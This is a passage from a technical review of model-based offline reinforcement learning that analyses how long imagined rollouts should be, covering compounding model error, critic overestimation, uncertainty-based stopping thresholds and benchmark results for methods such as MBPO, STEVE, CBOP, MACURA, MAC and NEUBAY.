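The usual proof adds a new misplaced fraction p at every step, and over many steps these fractions add up to more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted state distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − p)^t, which leads to

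value gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

This gives a bound of 49.7 for p = 0.01 and 83 for p = 0.05. No tighter bound is possible under these assumptions, because simple examples reach it. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the model never predicts a fall. The policy's real value is 50.3, and its value in the model is 100. The sum of predicted rewards is too high by only 0.4 over a ten-step rollout, but by 42 over 256 steps.

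The gap is this large because a robot that falls loses all future reward, while a model that misses the fall keeps predicting that reward. If the robot instead slipped into a slower gait with a reward of 0.9 per step, the same 1% error would produce a gap of 5.

### Wrong states and wrong rewards

A rollout can predict rewards accurately even when its predicted states are wrong. If a simulated runner is half a stride out of step with the real one, its legs are in different positions, but it moves at the same speed and earns about the same reward. The critic's target uses only the predicted rewards and the terminal bootstrap.

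Reward errors of opposite signs also partly cancel. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero-mean reward noise leaves the updates of REINFORCE, a basic method for training policies, correct on average. Using more rollouts reduces the variance that this noise adds, but it does not average out a systematic error.

Errors in the predicted states can still make the rewards wrong, because the model computes each reward from a state that may already have drifted. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound that separates the effect of these transition errors from that of errors in the reward model. The effect of a fixed reward-model error grows in proportion to the rollout length, while the effect of a transition error can grow with the square of the length, because the states drift further as the rewards accumulate. Going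 from 10 to 250 steps would multiply the first effect by 25 and the second by about 625. Like the simulation lemma, the bound describes a worst case, in which no errors cancel.

A small state error can also make the predicted reward badly wrong if it affects the one feature that determines the reward. In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) built a task in which an agent walks down a hallway towards a prize. Two lights are both on only when the agent has won the prize. One of their hand-coded models predicts averages, so when the agent arrives, the model predicts each light at a third of full brightness, which never happens in reality. The value table treats anything below half as off, so in effect the model never predicts the prize.

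Agents that used this model failed to learn the task, even when each target contained only one simulated step. Ordinary Q-learning, which uses no model, learned a good policy. The model predicted a third light badly at every step, but that light had little effect on the values in most states. The average error in predicted states is therefore a poor guide to the error in the target. The model's error also made the target too low in this task.

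### Replayed actions and reacting policies

The source of the actions also affects how fast errors compound. Suppose the state is a single number x, and each step changes it to 1.1x + a, where a is the action. The model instead predicts 1.1x + a + 0.01 at every step.

One way to test the model is to replay the same list of actions in the model and in reality. The gap between the two states then grows by 10% plus 0.01 at each step. In a rollout, however, the policy chooses each action from the simulated state. If its rule is a = −0.3x, each step multiplies the existing gap by 0.8 instead of 1.1.

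| Steps | Gap with replayed actions | Gap with a reacting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 1,378 | 0.05 |

The model is equally inaccurate in both columns. The policy keeps the gap small because it steers both the simulated and the real state towards zero. This effect appears in the bound by Xiao and colleagues as the constant K, which is small when the policy brings nearby states closer together. A policy that pushed states apart, such as a = 0.1x, would make the gap grow faster than replayed actions do.

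### A thousand steps of cart-pole

Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, tested this on cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. Their dataset held 20,000 steps from a random policy, which dropped the pole after 22 steps on average. The reward was 1 when the pole was upright and the cart was in the centre, and it fell as either moved away. The world model had four small networks, one per state variable, and a fifth network predicted the reward. To vary the model's quality, they also saved versions after 1, 10 and 100 passes through the data.

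When actions were replayed, the predictions drifted steadily away from the true trajectory. Better models stayed close for longer, but none did so for hundreds of steps. When a policy reacted to the simulated state, every model stayed close except the one trained for a single pass. The ten-pass model stayed close even though its one-step error was much larger than the fully trained model's.

They then used 1,000-step rollouts to estimate the value of a policy, with γ = 0.99 and no terminal bootstrap. They also trained a bootstrapped critic on the recorded steps. The table compares both estimates with the returns the policy obtained in the real environment, where the highest possible value is 100.

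| Value estimate | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with real returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped critic | 26.1 | 0.70 |
| 1,000-step rollouts | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| Network of the critic's size, fitted to the rollout values | 6.4 | 0.98 |

The last row shows that the critic's network was not too small. A network of the same size could represent the values fairly well once it had good targets, so the critic failed because of its bootstrapped targets.

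Wissmann and colleagues also changed neural fitted Q iteration, an offline form of Q-learning, to compute its targets with rollouts instead of the critic's value for the next state. The policy still took the action with the critic's highest estimate. They counted a policy as optimal if it kept the pole up for at least 5,000 steps in all 1,000 test episodes. Averaged over ten runs, 23.3% of iterations produced an optimal policy with rollouts, compared with 3.8% without them.

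The rollouts made each iteration much slower, so the rollout method ran for only 100 iterations, compared with 1,000 for the standard method. The standard method therefore found more optimal policies per run, about 38 compared with 23 for the rollout method. But an offline learner cannot test every policy in the real environment, so the share of policies that are good matters more than the number.

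The study shows that long rollouts do not always produce bad value estimates, but cart-pole is a favourable case for them. The state has only four variables, the motion is smooth, and a policy that balances the pole corrects small deviations. Such a policy also keeps the cart near the centre and the pole upright, which is where the random data lies. The critic, by contrast, had to estimate returns over hundreds of steps from episodes of about 22 steps.

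The results therefore provide little evidence about a walking robot, whose feet hit the ground and can slip, or about a task in which the best policy takes the agent far from the data. A dataset of one expert's behaviour would also be a harder test than one of random actions, because it would contain few alternatives to the expert's actions.

### Optimising against the model's mistakes

The main objection to long rollouts is that they may only move the overestimation from the critic to the model. Policy training favours actions with high predicted returns, and some predicted returns are high because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

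The bias arises for the same reason as the bias of the maximum in Q-learning, except that the maximum is taken over whole policies instead of single actions. Accurate predictions don't remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank a worse policy above a better one.

A critic's overestimation can reinforce itself, because when its estimates rise, its targets can rise too. In the method of Ni and colleagues, by contrast, the world model is finished before policy training starts, so training can find the model's errors but cannot enlarge them. If all predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, their discounted sum cannot exceed 100 at γ = 0.99, while the critics' estimates in the experiments of Sims and colleagues passed 10 billion. A bounded error can still be large enough to make training select a bad policy.

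Ni and colleagues also point to results from ADM-v2, a method that runs its model for entire episodes. It benefited most from long rollouts when it strongly penalised uncertain predictions. With a light penalty, very long rollouts could worsen its performance. This fits the objection, although ordinary compounding error would have the same effect.

Model errors can also raise a target through the critic's values for states that do not exist, the hallucinated values described earlier. To expose them, Aminmansour and colleagues designed a grid of 42 by 42 cells with a reward at the centre and a border the agent cannot enter. Their model was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border. All values started at 1, and real experience could never correct the border cells' values. In the three methods that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states, the high values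 spread inwards, and agents near the edge headed for the border instead of the goal.

They found similar failures with learned models, where they had planted no errors. On two of three standard tasks, the same three methods did worse than Q-learning without a model. On the third, cart-pole, only one method failed to beat Q-learning. That method used multi-step targets from forward rollouts, as long-rollout methods do, but still bootstrapped from the last imagined state.

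The 1,000-step rollouts of Wissmann and colleagues didn't use a bootstrapped terminal value, so they had no error from that source. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the terminal bootstrap having less weight as rollouts get longer, although rewards predicted after a rollout enters an impossible state still count.

### How optimistic are current world models?

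*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) gives the clearest recent example of optimism. It examined DIAMOND, a system that trains its policy inside a learned model of the game, on the video game Pong. Over 48 random seeds, the predicted return was never below the real one. In one episode, the model awarded a point that the real game did not. This happened after the imagined game had drifted from the real one, so testing the model one step at a time on the real trajectory did not reveal the mistake.

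Models that predict videos of robots often show the same bias, even for policies trained elsewhere. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates inside world models with those in a simulator. Two of the models systematically overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. The paper suggests that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations may still predict success too often when a policy departs from those demonstrations.

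*DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar pattern when it fed recorded actions from four policies into its baseline model. A line fitted to the results gives a predicted success rate of about 18% when the real rate is 10%, and 91% when the real rate is 90%. The model overestimated success because it showed some failed grasps as successful. Further training on the effects of different actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and left almost no overall bias.

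*WoVR* (2026) describes how such errors can build up, in long rollouts from the start of a task, into a false signal of success. The policy then learns to produce that signal instead of completing the task. *WoVR* therefore starts rollouts close to the decisive moments, so that fewer errors accumulate before them.

The bias can also be downward. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a reference model underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in its model and on real robots. This correlation covers only six combinations of task and policy, and it could be just as high if the model overestimated every success rate by the same amount.

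*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a simple swing-up task. It attributes this partly to short predictions and replanning at every step, so the result is weak evidence about long rollouts.

Most of these robot comparisons used policies that had not trained inside the model under test, so they measure how optimistic a model is before any policy has learned to exploit it. The Pong result bears more directly on the objection because its policy trained inside the model. The robot models all predict images and mostly classify outcomes as success or failure. Their errors may therefore differ in size from those on D4RL, where models predict joint positions, speeds and a reward at every step.

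### What layer normalisation limits

Ni and colleagues reduce compounding error by adding layer normalisation to the world model, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. Yue and colleagues had used layer normalisation in the critic to stop values from diverging.

The network predicts the change from the current state s to the next state. Suppose its last hidden layer has k features. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so their squares add up to k and the list of features, taken as a vector, has length √k. The next operation, called ReLU, replaces negative features with zero, which cannot make the vector longer. The output weights W can then stretch it by at most a factor ‖W‖, so

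‖ŝ′ − s‖ ≤ √k ‖W‖.

Over H steps, the largest possible moves add up to

‖ŝ_H − s₀‖ ≤ H √k ‖W‖.

The distance from the start can therefore grow only linearly with the rollout length. Without layer normalisation, a larger state can produce larger features and so a larger move, which makes the next state larger still, so the predictions can grow exponentially.

The bound limits how far the predicted state can move, but a model can satisfy it and still be wrong. A model that always predicts no movement satisfies it with W = 0, and a model that predicts the robot will move backwards when it should run forwards can satisfy it too. The bound is also loose. With 200 features, as in the locomotion models, and an assumed ‖W‖ of 0.1, the state could move by up to 1.4 per step and 362 over 256 steps.

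The network predicts the reward from the same normalised features, so by the same argument each predicted reward is limited in size, apart from a constant offset. Predicted rewards therefore cannot grow without limit, but they can still be consistently too high.

To measure the effect, Ni and colleagues tested models trained on six datasets with three kinds of recorded behaviour each, for a total of 18 setups. In each setup, they ran 200 rollouts from real starting states, replayed the recorded actions and compared the predictions with what actually happened. Each rollout ran for the whole episode unless the numbers became too large for the computer to store.

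| | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Setups in which the worst errors exploded (95th percentile) | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Setups in which the median error exploded | 12 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

In one HalfCheetah example without layer normalisation, the predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps. Layer normalisation kept the errors in the predicted rewards from exploding as well. In the six setups where the median error did not explode without layer normalisation, the versions with and without it did about equally well.

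Divergence also depended on the training data. Models trained on the narrower medium and medium-expert datasets tended to diverge faster than those trained on medium-replay. The only two setups without any explosion used models trained on medium-replay data, which includes random actions, and tested them on random actions. Models trained on random data handled random actions but diverged on the actions of better policies.

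The test is harsher than a real rollout in one respect, because it replays recorded actions and no policy reacts to the simulated state to correct the drift. It is milder in another, because the recorded actions were not chosen for their high predicted rewards, as they would be in policy training. Layer normalisation prevents the explosion in both cases, but a policy can still exploit the remaining errors. This is one reason why Ni and colleagues also stop a rollout when the predictions of the models in their ensemble differ too much.

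## How is the rollout length chosen?

A longer rollout helps as long as each added step removes more of the critic's error than it adds through the model. Suppose the critic's value is too high by ε wherever the rollout ends, and the next predicted reward is too high by b. One more step discounts the terminal error once more, from ε to γε, and adds b. (Both changes enter the target with the weight γ^H, which cancels.) The step therefore lowers the total bias exactly when

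b < (1 − γ) ε.

When γ = 0.99 and the critic's value estimate is too high by ε = 50, adding a step to the rollout reduces overestimation as long as the predicted reward for that step is too high by less than 0.5. If the critic's estimate is too high by only 5, the limit drops to 0.05, so rollouts should be shorter when the critic is more accurate.

Suppose the reward bias grows by 0.005 per step. It reaches the first limit after 100 steps and the second after 10:

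| Rollout length | Total bias if the critic is 50 too high | Total bias if the critic is 5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 45.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 31.7 | 15.2 |
| 300 | 42.6 | 40.4 |

The critic's error usually changes along the rollout. If it is ε_H at the current last state and ε_(H+1) at the next one, the condition becomes

b < ε_H − γ ε_(H+1).

If the critic's error is 50 at the current state and 45 at the next, the limit is 5.45. If the error rises to 50.5 at the next state, the limit is 0.005, and if it rises to 51, the target gets worse even when the model predicts the reward perfectly. When the predicted states are correct, the right-hand side is the critic's one-step error, so the rule compares the model's error with the critic's over the same step.

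Checking one step at a time can stop a rollout too early. In the earlier example, the critic's error jumps tenfold within ten steps and then stays level. The rule stops the rollout at once, although a rollout of 230 steps or more would beat the original estimate.

An offline learner can't measure either side of the inequality. Measuring b requires the real reward in a situation that the dataset may not contain, and measuring ε requires the true value of the current policy. The learner can compute how much the target changes when the rollout gets one step longer, but a fall in the target could mean either that the critic's estimate was too high or that the new predicted reward is too low. Practical methods therefore use substitutes for the two errors or a fixed rollout length.

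### Short rollouts of a fixed length

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) made short rollouts the standard choice. Its method, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), is for agents that can keep collecting data. It trains soft actor-critic on many short rollouts that branch from recorded states.

They bound how far the policy's real return can fall below its return under this scheme. For rollouts of k steps, the bound is 2 r_max times

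γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1 − γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ).

Here ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on the old policy's states. Adding a step lowers the first two terms by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) in total and raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The increase is always at least twice the decrease, so the bound is best at k = 0, which means not using the model.

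Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, because the bound assumes nothing about how well the model generalises to a new policy. To measure this, they trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on later policies without retraining it. The model's error rose as the policies moved away from the original one, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's error under the new policy, the cost of a step falls to ε_m′/(1 − γ), and another step pays while

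ε_m′ < γ^k ε_π.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, this allows 11 steps if ε_m′ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05.

Neither version of the bound includes the critic's error. In both, a longer rollout helps only by replacing the old policy's behaviour with the new policy's. The analysis therefore justifies using a model, but we can't use it to determine how long a rollout must be to reduce overestimation.

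The experiments supported short rollouts more directly. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, and Janner and colleagues found that a constant length of one step kept much of the benefit. They judged the model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on these performed worse than policies trained on shorter rollouts. At 500 steps, the model's predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

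This test covered one task and used the same length for every rollout, regardless of how reliable the model was where the rollout started. The agent also learned online, so its critic's error had less chance to persist. Offline methods still adopted similar lengths. MOPO, for example, typically uses one to five steps, according to Ni and colleagues.

### Weighting several lengths at once

A rollout of H steps also contains every shorter rollout from the same start. Buckman and colleagues use all of them in STEVE (stochastic ensemble value expansion). STEVE trains ensembles of transition models, reward models and critics, and computes the target for each length with every combination of the three. This gives a mean T_i and a variance v_i for each length i. The final target is a weighted average of the means:

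target = (Σ T_i/v_i) / (Σ 1/v_i).

Suppose the ensembles give these results for three lengths:

| Steps | Mean target | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 52 | 25 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 40 | 400 | 0.05 |

The combined target is about 53. Short rollouts have a high variance and get less weight when the critics disagree strongly, and the same happens to long rollouts when the models disagree strongly after a few steps.

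The formula comes from minimising the target's mean squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance. Buckman and colleagues could not find a reliable way to estimate the bias, so they minimised only the variance. They also treated the targets for different lengths as independent, although these targets share predicted rewards. Accounting for this overlap gave slightly better performance in early tests but made the method much slower.

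STEVE converged to the correct values about twice as fast as one-step learning in the 100-step chain with a faulty model, where fixed-length value expansion had diverged. On several of the hardest simulated robot tasks, it was the only method tested that learned significantly within 5 million frames. The agents in these experiments could still collect data during training.

*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong, Wang et al., 2022) adapted the idea to offline learning. Its method, CBOP, treats the target for each rollout length as a noisy measurement of the policy's value in the model. If the noise is normally distributed and no value is preferred in advance, Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution for that value, with the same weighted average as in STEVE as its mean μ and a variance σ² of 1/(Σ 1/v_i).

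CBOP then uses a deliberately low estimate as the target,

target = μ − ψσ,

where ψ sets the degree of conservatism. In the example, σ is about 4.4, so ψ = 2 lowers the target from 53 to about 44. On the Hopper random dataset, the target values diverged without this deduction. Weighting by variance was therefore not enough to control overestimation offline.

CBOP also relied less on the model as its critic improved. On the same dataset, the average rollout length, weighted by each length's share of the target, started high and then fell. This matches the stopping rule, which favors shorter rollouts when the critic's error is smaller. Jeong and colleagues reported that CBOP achieved the best results at the time on 11 of 18 D4RL datasets.

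CBOP's σ can be too small because it also treats the targets as independent. If 11 targets each have a standard deviation of 10 and share the same error, their average still has a standard deviation of 10, but the formula gives 3.0. The setting ψ then has to make up for the difference.

### Agreement without accuracy

The stopping rule concerns bias, but these weights depend on variance, which is small whenever the ensemble's members agree closely, even on a wrong value. Suppose the critics make the one-step target 50 too high with a standard deviation of 1, while a long rollout's target is only 5 too high with a standard deviation of 5. Inverse-variance weighting gives the one-step target 96% of the weight, so the combined target is 48 too high, compared with 27.5 for a plain average.

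This can happen because the members of an ensemble learn from similar data and often share weaknesses. Critics trained on inflated targets can all learn inflated values. Models that are too simple for the environment can all converge to the same wrong prediction, and more data makes them agree more closely without correcting the error.

Talvitie and colleagues constructed a case where the variance falls while the prediction gets worse. In their hallway task, two lights together signal a win. One of their models gives each light an independent one-in-three chance of turning on when the agent arrives, so it predicts a win one time in nine. The agent samples several rollouts from this model and gives less weight to targets that vary widely between them. This weighting worked well enough in this version of the task for the model to be useful.

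They then added eight more prize lights without changing the task. The model now predicted a win once in 59,049 attempts, and the variance from winning or not winning fell almost 6,000-fold. The weighting therefore gave the model more weight, even though it was now more misleading. The agents did worse than Q-learning without a model, whether they sampled 10 or 40 rollouts at each step.

Using the range between the highest and lowest sampled targets helped, but with 40 rollouts the agent still did worse than Q-learning because it often failed to sample a win. To solve this, Talvitie and colleagues used bounding-box inference, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every state variable through the rollout. The resulting range does not depend on the probability the model assigns to each outcome, and they found that it could reliably guide when to use the model.

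### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A rollout can also continue until the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) argues that a model is accurate only in some parts of the state space, so rollouts from different starting states should have different lengths. Its method, MACURA, starts many rollouts in parallel and measures how much the ensemble's predictions differ at the first step. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these differences, averaged over all rounds of rollouts so far and multiplied by an adjustable factor. MACURA ends each rollout at the first step where the predictions differ by more than the threshold, and discards that step.

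MACURA also caps every rollout at ten steps. The threshold limits the error of each step, but small errors can still add up over a long rollout. In theory, a rollout should stop when the real trajectory would leave the region where the model is accurate, too. The algorithm has no access to that trajectory, so it checks only the imagined one.

On most of the simulated robot tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO. On Humanoid, which simulates a human body, learning became unstable when the adjustable factor was too high, as expected if the policy exploits the model's errors. It also became unstable when the factor was too low. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that very strict thresholds leave the critic with too narrow a range of data, so it overfits.

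Ni and colleagues compare their rule with those of five earlier methods. M2AC, MACURA and its successor Infoprop are for agents that can still collect data, while MOPP and TATU work offline.

| Method | A rollout stops when the uncertainty is | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| M2AC | among the highest 25% at the current step | 10 |
| MACURA | above a threshold based on the 95% quantile of first steps | 10 |
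| Infoprop | too high at one step or in total along the rollout | about 50 |
| MOPP | above the 85% quantile of the dataset | 16 |
| TATU | above half the dataset's maximum | 5 |
| Ni and colleagues | above the ζ quantile of the dataset | rest of the episode |

M2AC's rule stops a fixed share of rollouts at each step, however accurate the model is. If that share is a quarter, about 6% of rollouts remain after ten steps.

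### A threshold from the dataset and no short cap

Ni and colleagues measure uncertainty as the standard deviation across the ensemble members' average predictions for a given state and action. They compute it for every recorded step and set the threshold at the ζ-quantile, the value that a fraction ζ of those steps do not exceed. The threshold therefore adapts to each dataset's scale of uncertainty. Their default, ζ = 1.0, sets the threshold at the highest uncertainty in the dataset. This setting gave the best scores on almost all datasets.

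A small change in ζ can greatly change the rollout length. If every imagined step had the same chance of exceeding the threshold as a recorded one, independently of the others, rollouts would last 1/(1 − ζ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for ζ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Real rollout lengths differ from these averages because uncertain steps tend to occur together and the policy may leave the recorded states. At ζ = 1.0, a rollout stops for uncertainty only when it reaches a step more uncertain than any in the dataset, so a single unusually uncertain recorded step can raise the threshold considerably.

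Ni and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 world models, and each rollout proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one model at random and uses it for the whole rollout. MBPO instead picks a new one at every step. Keeping the same model treats it as one complete hypothesis about how the environment works.
2. It picks a starting state from any point in a recorded episode, together with everything that happened before it. If all rollouts started at the beginning of an episode, model errors would make later states hard to reach.
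3. The policy chooses an action based on this history, and the selected model predicts the reward and next state.
4. The algorithm computes the disagreement of all 100 models about this step and adds the step to the history.
5. The rollout ends if the robot has fallen or otherwise ended the episode, if the disagreement exceeds the threshold, or if the episode has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, it returns to step 3.

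The maximum length includes the recorded steps before the rollout. In a 1,000-step episode, a rollout that starts at step 400 can last at most 600 steps.

The policy needs the history to infer which model it is in. It can adapt to the real environment in the same way.

The earlier methods use their thresholds to keep rollouts short and limit model error. Ni and colleagues want rollouts to be as long as the model's accuracy allows, because they use no explicit conservatism to control the critic's overestimation. But their threshold accounts only for the model's error, so it stays the same whether the critic overestimates by 5 or by 50. By setting ζ = 1.0, they in effect assume that the critic's error is usually the larger problem.

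Stopping a rollout when model uncertainty is high also has a drawback, because the target then relies on the critic's value at a state with little data. If a rollout stops after 20 steps, that value still has a weight of 0.82 at γ = 0.99. MOReL avoids this by sending the agent to an artificial end state with a large penalty as soon as the models' predictions differ too much. This removes the critic's value estimate from the target, but it is a strong form of explicit conservatism.

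The rule can work only if disagreement reflects the model's error. On one HalfCheetah dataset, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and the accumulated error in the predicted states. This is good evidence that the threshold stops many bad rollouts there. The correlation does not show whether the predicted rewards are too high, which is what matters for overestimation.

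### Predicting blocks of actions

Running the model on its own output fewer times can also make longer rollouts worthwhile. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park and colleagues train a model that takes a state and a block of ten actions, called an action chunk, and directly predicts the state ten steps later and the discounted sum of the ten rewards. A 100-step rollout then takes ten predictions.

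The stopping rule has the same form for chunks. Another chunk of n steps lowers the bias if the error in its predicted reward sum is below (1 − γ^n) ε, which is 4.8 for n = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 50. Chunks help if one direct prediction of the ten rewards is more accurate than ten predictions in a row.

Park and colleagues compared models with chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions along 100-step recorded trajectories in a robotic puzzle task. Longer chunks greatly reduced the accumulated state error, while the error of the single-step model diverged. However, the policy must choose a whole chunk without observing the states in between, so it cannot correct small deviations at every step. Overly long chunks produced worse policies, but without chunks the method failed completely on the hardest block-moving task.

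Their method, MAC, also limits the policy much as BCQ does. A generative model proposes chunks like those in the dataset (32 during testing), and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value.

Park and colleagues tested MAC on datasets of 100 million steps, always with ten chunks of ten actions. In the cube tasks, a robotic arm moves two or eight blocks, and in the maze tasks, a simulated humanoid must walk to a goal. The table compares MAC's success rates, in per cent, with those of the best of four earlier model-based methods and the best of three model-free methods.

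| Task | MAC | Best earlier model-based method | Best method without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 100 | 37 | 95 |
| Eight cubes | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| 4 × 5 puzzle | 99 | 1 | 91 |
| Medium maze | 36 | 27 | 98 |
| Giant maze | 0 | 0 | 82 |

MAC matched or beat every other method on the four arm tasks, but in the mazes it did much worse than methods without a model. Park and colleagues attribute the poor maze results to the humanoid's contacts with the ground, which are hard to predict and make its movements change abruptly. A fixed length of 100 steps was therefore too long for the model in some tasks, even though the model covered those steps in only ten predictions.

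MAC's success depended on its policy as well as its long rollouts. On five smaller tasks, Park and colleagues replaced the policy with one that samples chunks from a normal distribution, and MAC's success rate was at most 2%. When they kept the generative model but trained the policy by gradient ascent on the critic instead of choosing among proposals, success fell from 100% to 40% on one task and from 50% to 2% on another. MAC's results therefore support combining long rollouts with a policy that stays close to the data, and staying close to the data is a form of explicit conservatism.

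## What happened when rollouts were made hundreds of steps long?

Two studies from 2026 used rollouts of hundreds of steps in offline learning, where one to five steps had been usual. Ni and colleagues removed the penalties that earlier methods relied on. Their agents performed nearly as well as the leading methods with long rollouts but mostly failed with short ones. The second study kept a penalty and ran every rollout for a whole episode, and its agents scored higher than those of Ni and colleagues.

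### A bandit with an untried arm

Ni and colleagues call their method NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". It looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the models in its ensemble, whereas a conservative method looks for the policy that does best if the environment is about as bad as the data allows.

The two slot-machine arms mentioned earlier show the difference. The first arm pays 1 on half of its pulls and nothing otherwise. The dataset holds 1,000 pulls of this arm and none of the second. The ensemble's predictions differ much more for the second arm, so an agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls the first, even when the second pays 99% of the time.

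Without the penalty, the agent trains on some models where the second arm is better and some where it is worse. The best policy on average is to try the second arm for a while and then stay with whichever arm pays more. Suppose the agent makes ten trial pulls in an episode of 100 and then always chooses correctly. The trial lowers the average reward from 0.50 to 0.45 if the second arm pays 1% of the time, and raises it to 0.99 if that arm pays 99% of the time.

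Ni and colleagues tested five payout rates for the second arm. Their agent did slightly worse than a conservative one when the second arm was the worse choice, and clearly better when it was the better one. They therefore expect the approach to help most when good actions are rare in the data. If the data already comes from a good policy, there is less to discover, and the trial pulls mostly just reduce the reward.

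In the bandit, actions don't affect later states, so the agent has no later values to misestimate. In a task with many steps, penalties also limit the critic's overestimates, and without them the critic can overvalue unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues rely on long rollouts to limit overestimation instead, because the terminal bootstrap's weight, γ^H, shrinks as the rollout length H grows.

### One hundred models and a policy with memory

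NEUBAY trains 128 networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data. Each rollout uses one model and follows the procedure described earlier, with a default stopping threshold of ζ = 1.0.

The policy and the critic are recurrent networks, whose memory of the episode so far lets the policy adapt the way the bandit agent does. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so Ni and colleagues use a type of recurrent network that can retain information for that long.

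Long rollouts added little computing time. Generating 100 of them in parallel took about five seconds on one graphics processor. Training the models took about six hours per run on one HalfCheetah dataset, and training the agent took 4.4 hours.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. Twenty-four come from D4RL: the 12 locomotion datasets, six from Adroit and six from AntMaze. The other nine come from NeoRL, a benchmark with nearly the same walking robots but less varied data, because the policies that collected it acted more predictably.

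### Shorter rollouts, higher estimates and lower scores

With ζ = 1.0, the rollouts were far longer than in most earlier work. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps. The 75th percentile is a high estimate of the typical length.

Ni and colleagues then shortened the rollouts, either by lowering ζ, which stops a rollout at a lower level of disagreement, or by replacing the threshold with fixed lengths. The table gives average scores over the 28 datasets they used for these tests. NEUBAY scored close to zero on the other five, whatever its settings.

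| Rollouts | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit (3 datasets) | AntMaze (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| ζ = 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| ζ = 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| ζ = 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Fixed, 256 steps (32 in Adroit) | 70.6 | 62.8 | 35.8 | 33.2 |
| Fixed, 10 steps | 24.8 | 23.2 | 20.6 | 36.5 |
| Fixed, 3 steps | 14.8 | 14.5 | 2.4 | 14.6 |

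At ζ = 0.9, rollouts lasted roughly one to ten steps, and the agent scored 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets. It scored that low on six datasets at ζ = 0.99 and on none at ζ = 0.999. In the failed runs, the critic's average estimate for the recorded states and actions was far above the policy's actual return.

Lowering ζ shortens rollouts and also makes them end in more familiar states. Fixing the rollout length removes this second effect, and the locomotion scores still collapsed when rollouts were short. Rollouts of 256 steps did nearly as well as the threshold on NeoRL but scored almost ten points lower on D4RL. Most of that gap came from Walker2d and Hopper, including a drop from 106.4 to 60.2 on Walker2d medium.

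On the locomotion tasks, longer rollouts lowered the value estimates and raised the real scores. The opposite should have happened if the model had been a larger source of overestimation than the critic, so these results also count against the objection that long rollouts merely move the overestimation from the critic to the model.

The robots differed greatly in how much they depended on long rollouts. The next table averages the four D4RL datasets for each one.

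| Robot | ζ = 1.0 | ζ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.3 | 60.0 |
| Hopper | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 90.1 | 3.7 |

Sims and colleagues found the same split when they ran short rollouts in the real simulator. Hopper and Walker2d collapsed, but HalfCheetah mostly did not. An episode ends when Hopper or Walker2d falls, while HalfCheetah always runs for the full 1,000 steps. Neither study tested whether this difference explains the split.

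The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for ζ = 1.0 and kept them when they changed the rollout length. Short rollouts might have done better with settings tuned for them. Retuning could plausibly close a gap of a few points, but is unlikely to close one as large as the fall from 80.1 to 22.5.

### Where shorter rollouts did as well or better

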